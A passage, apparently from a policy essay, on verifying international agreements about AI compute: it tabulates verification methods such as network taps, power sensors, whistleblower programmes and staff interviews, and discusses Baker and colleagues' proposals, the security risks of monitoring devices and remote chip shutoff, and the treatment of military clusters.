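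| Network taps | Compare data passing between chips with the declared work | Needs suitable devices and methods of analysis |
| Power and other sensors | Check whether the declared work accounts for all the activity | Needs sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and better models |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations privately | Ready to set up |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents |
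| Intelligence agencies | Look for violations and hidden sites | Already exist, but others can't easily check their claims |

States could begin with the staff and intelligence layers, though nobody knows how effective they would be. The technical layers could eventually give stronger evidence, but they could probably be evaded until researchers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues call for pilot projects and for experts to try to break the systems before governments rely on them.

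The technical layers are promising because they could allow verification without exposing secrets. A device that could confirm that a cluster had run only its declared work, without revealing the model or the data, would largely remove the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Managed access in nuclear inspections has the same aim.

These systems could also be dangerous. A flaw in a monitoring device might let a rival steal the model the device was meant to protect, and chips that could be switched off remotely would give great power to whoever controlled the switch. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

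None of this would reassure a rival about military models if the agreement let states keep military clusters outside it. The states would at least have to declare how many chips those clusters contained, and then search for undeclared ones. The agreement could treat a state's refusal to cooperate as a violation. Baker and colleagues note that there is precedent in nuclear non-proliferation for presuming the worst in such cases, but Iraq's obstruction of inspectors shows the risk of relying on that presumption alone.
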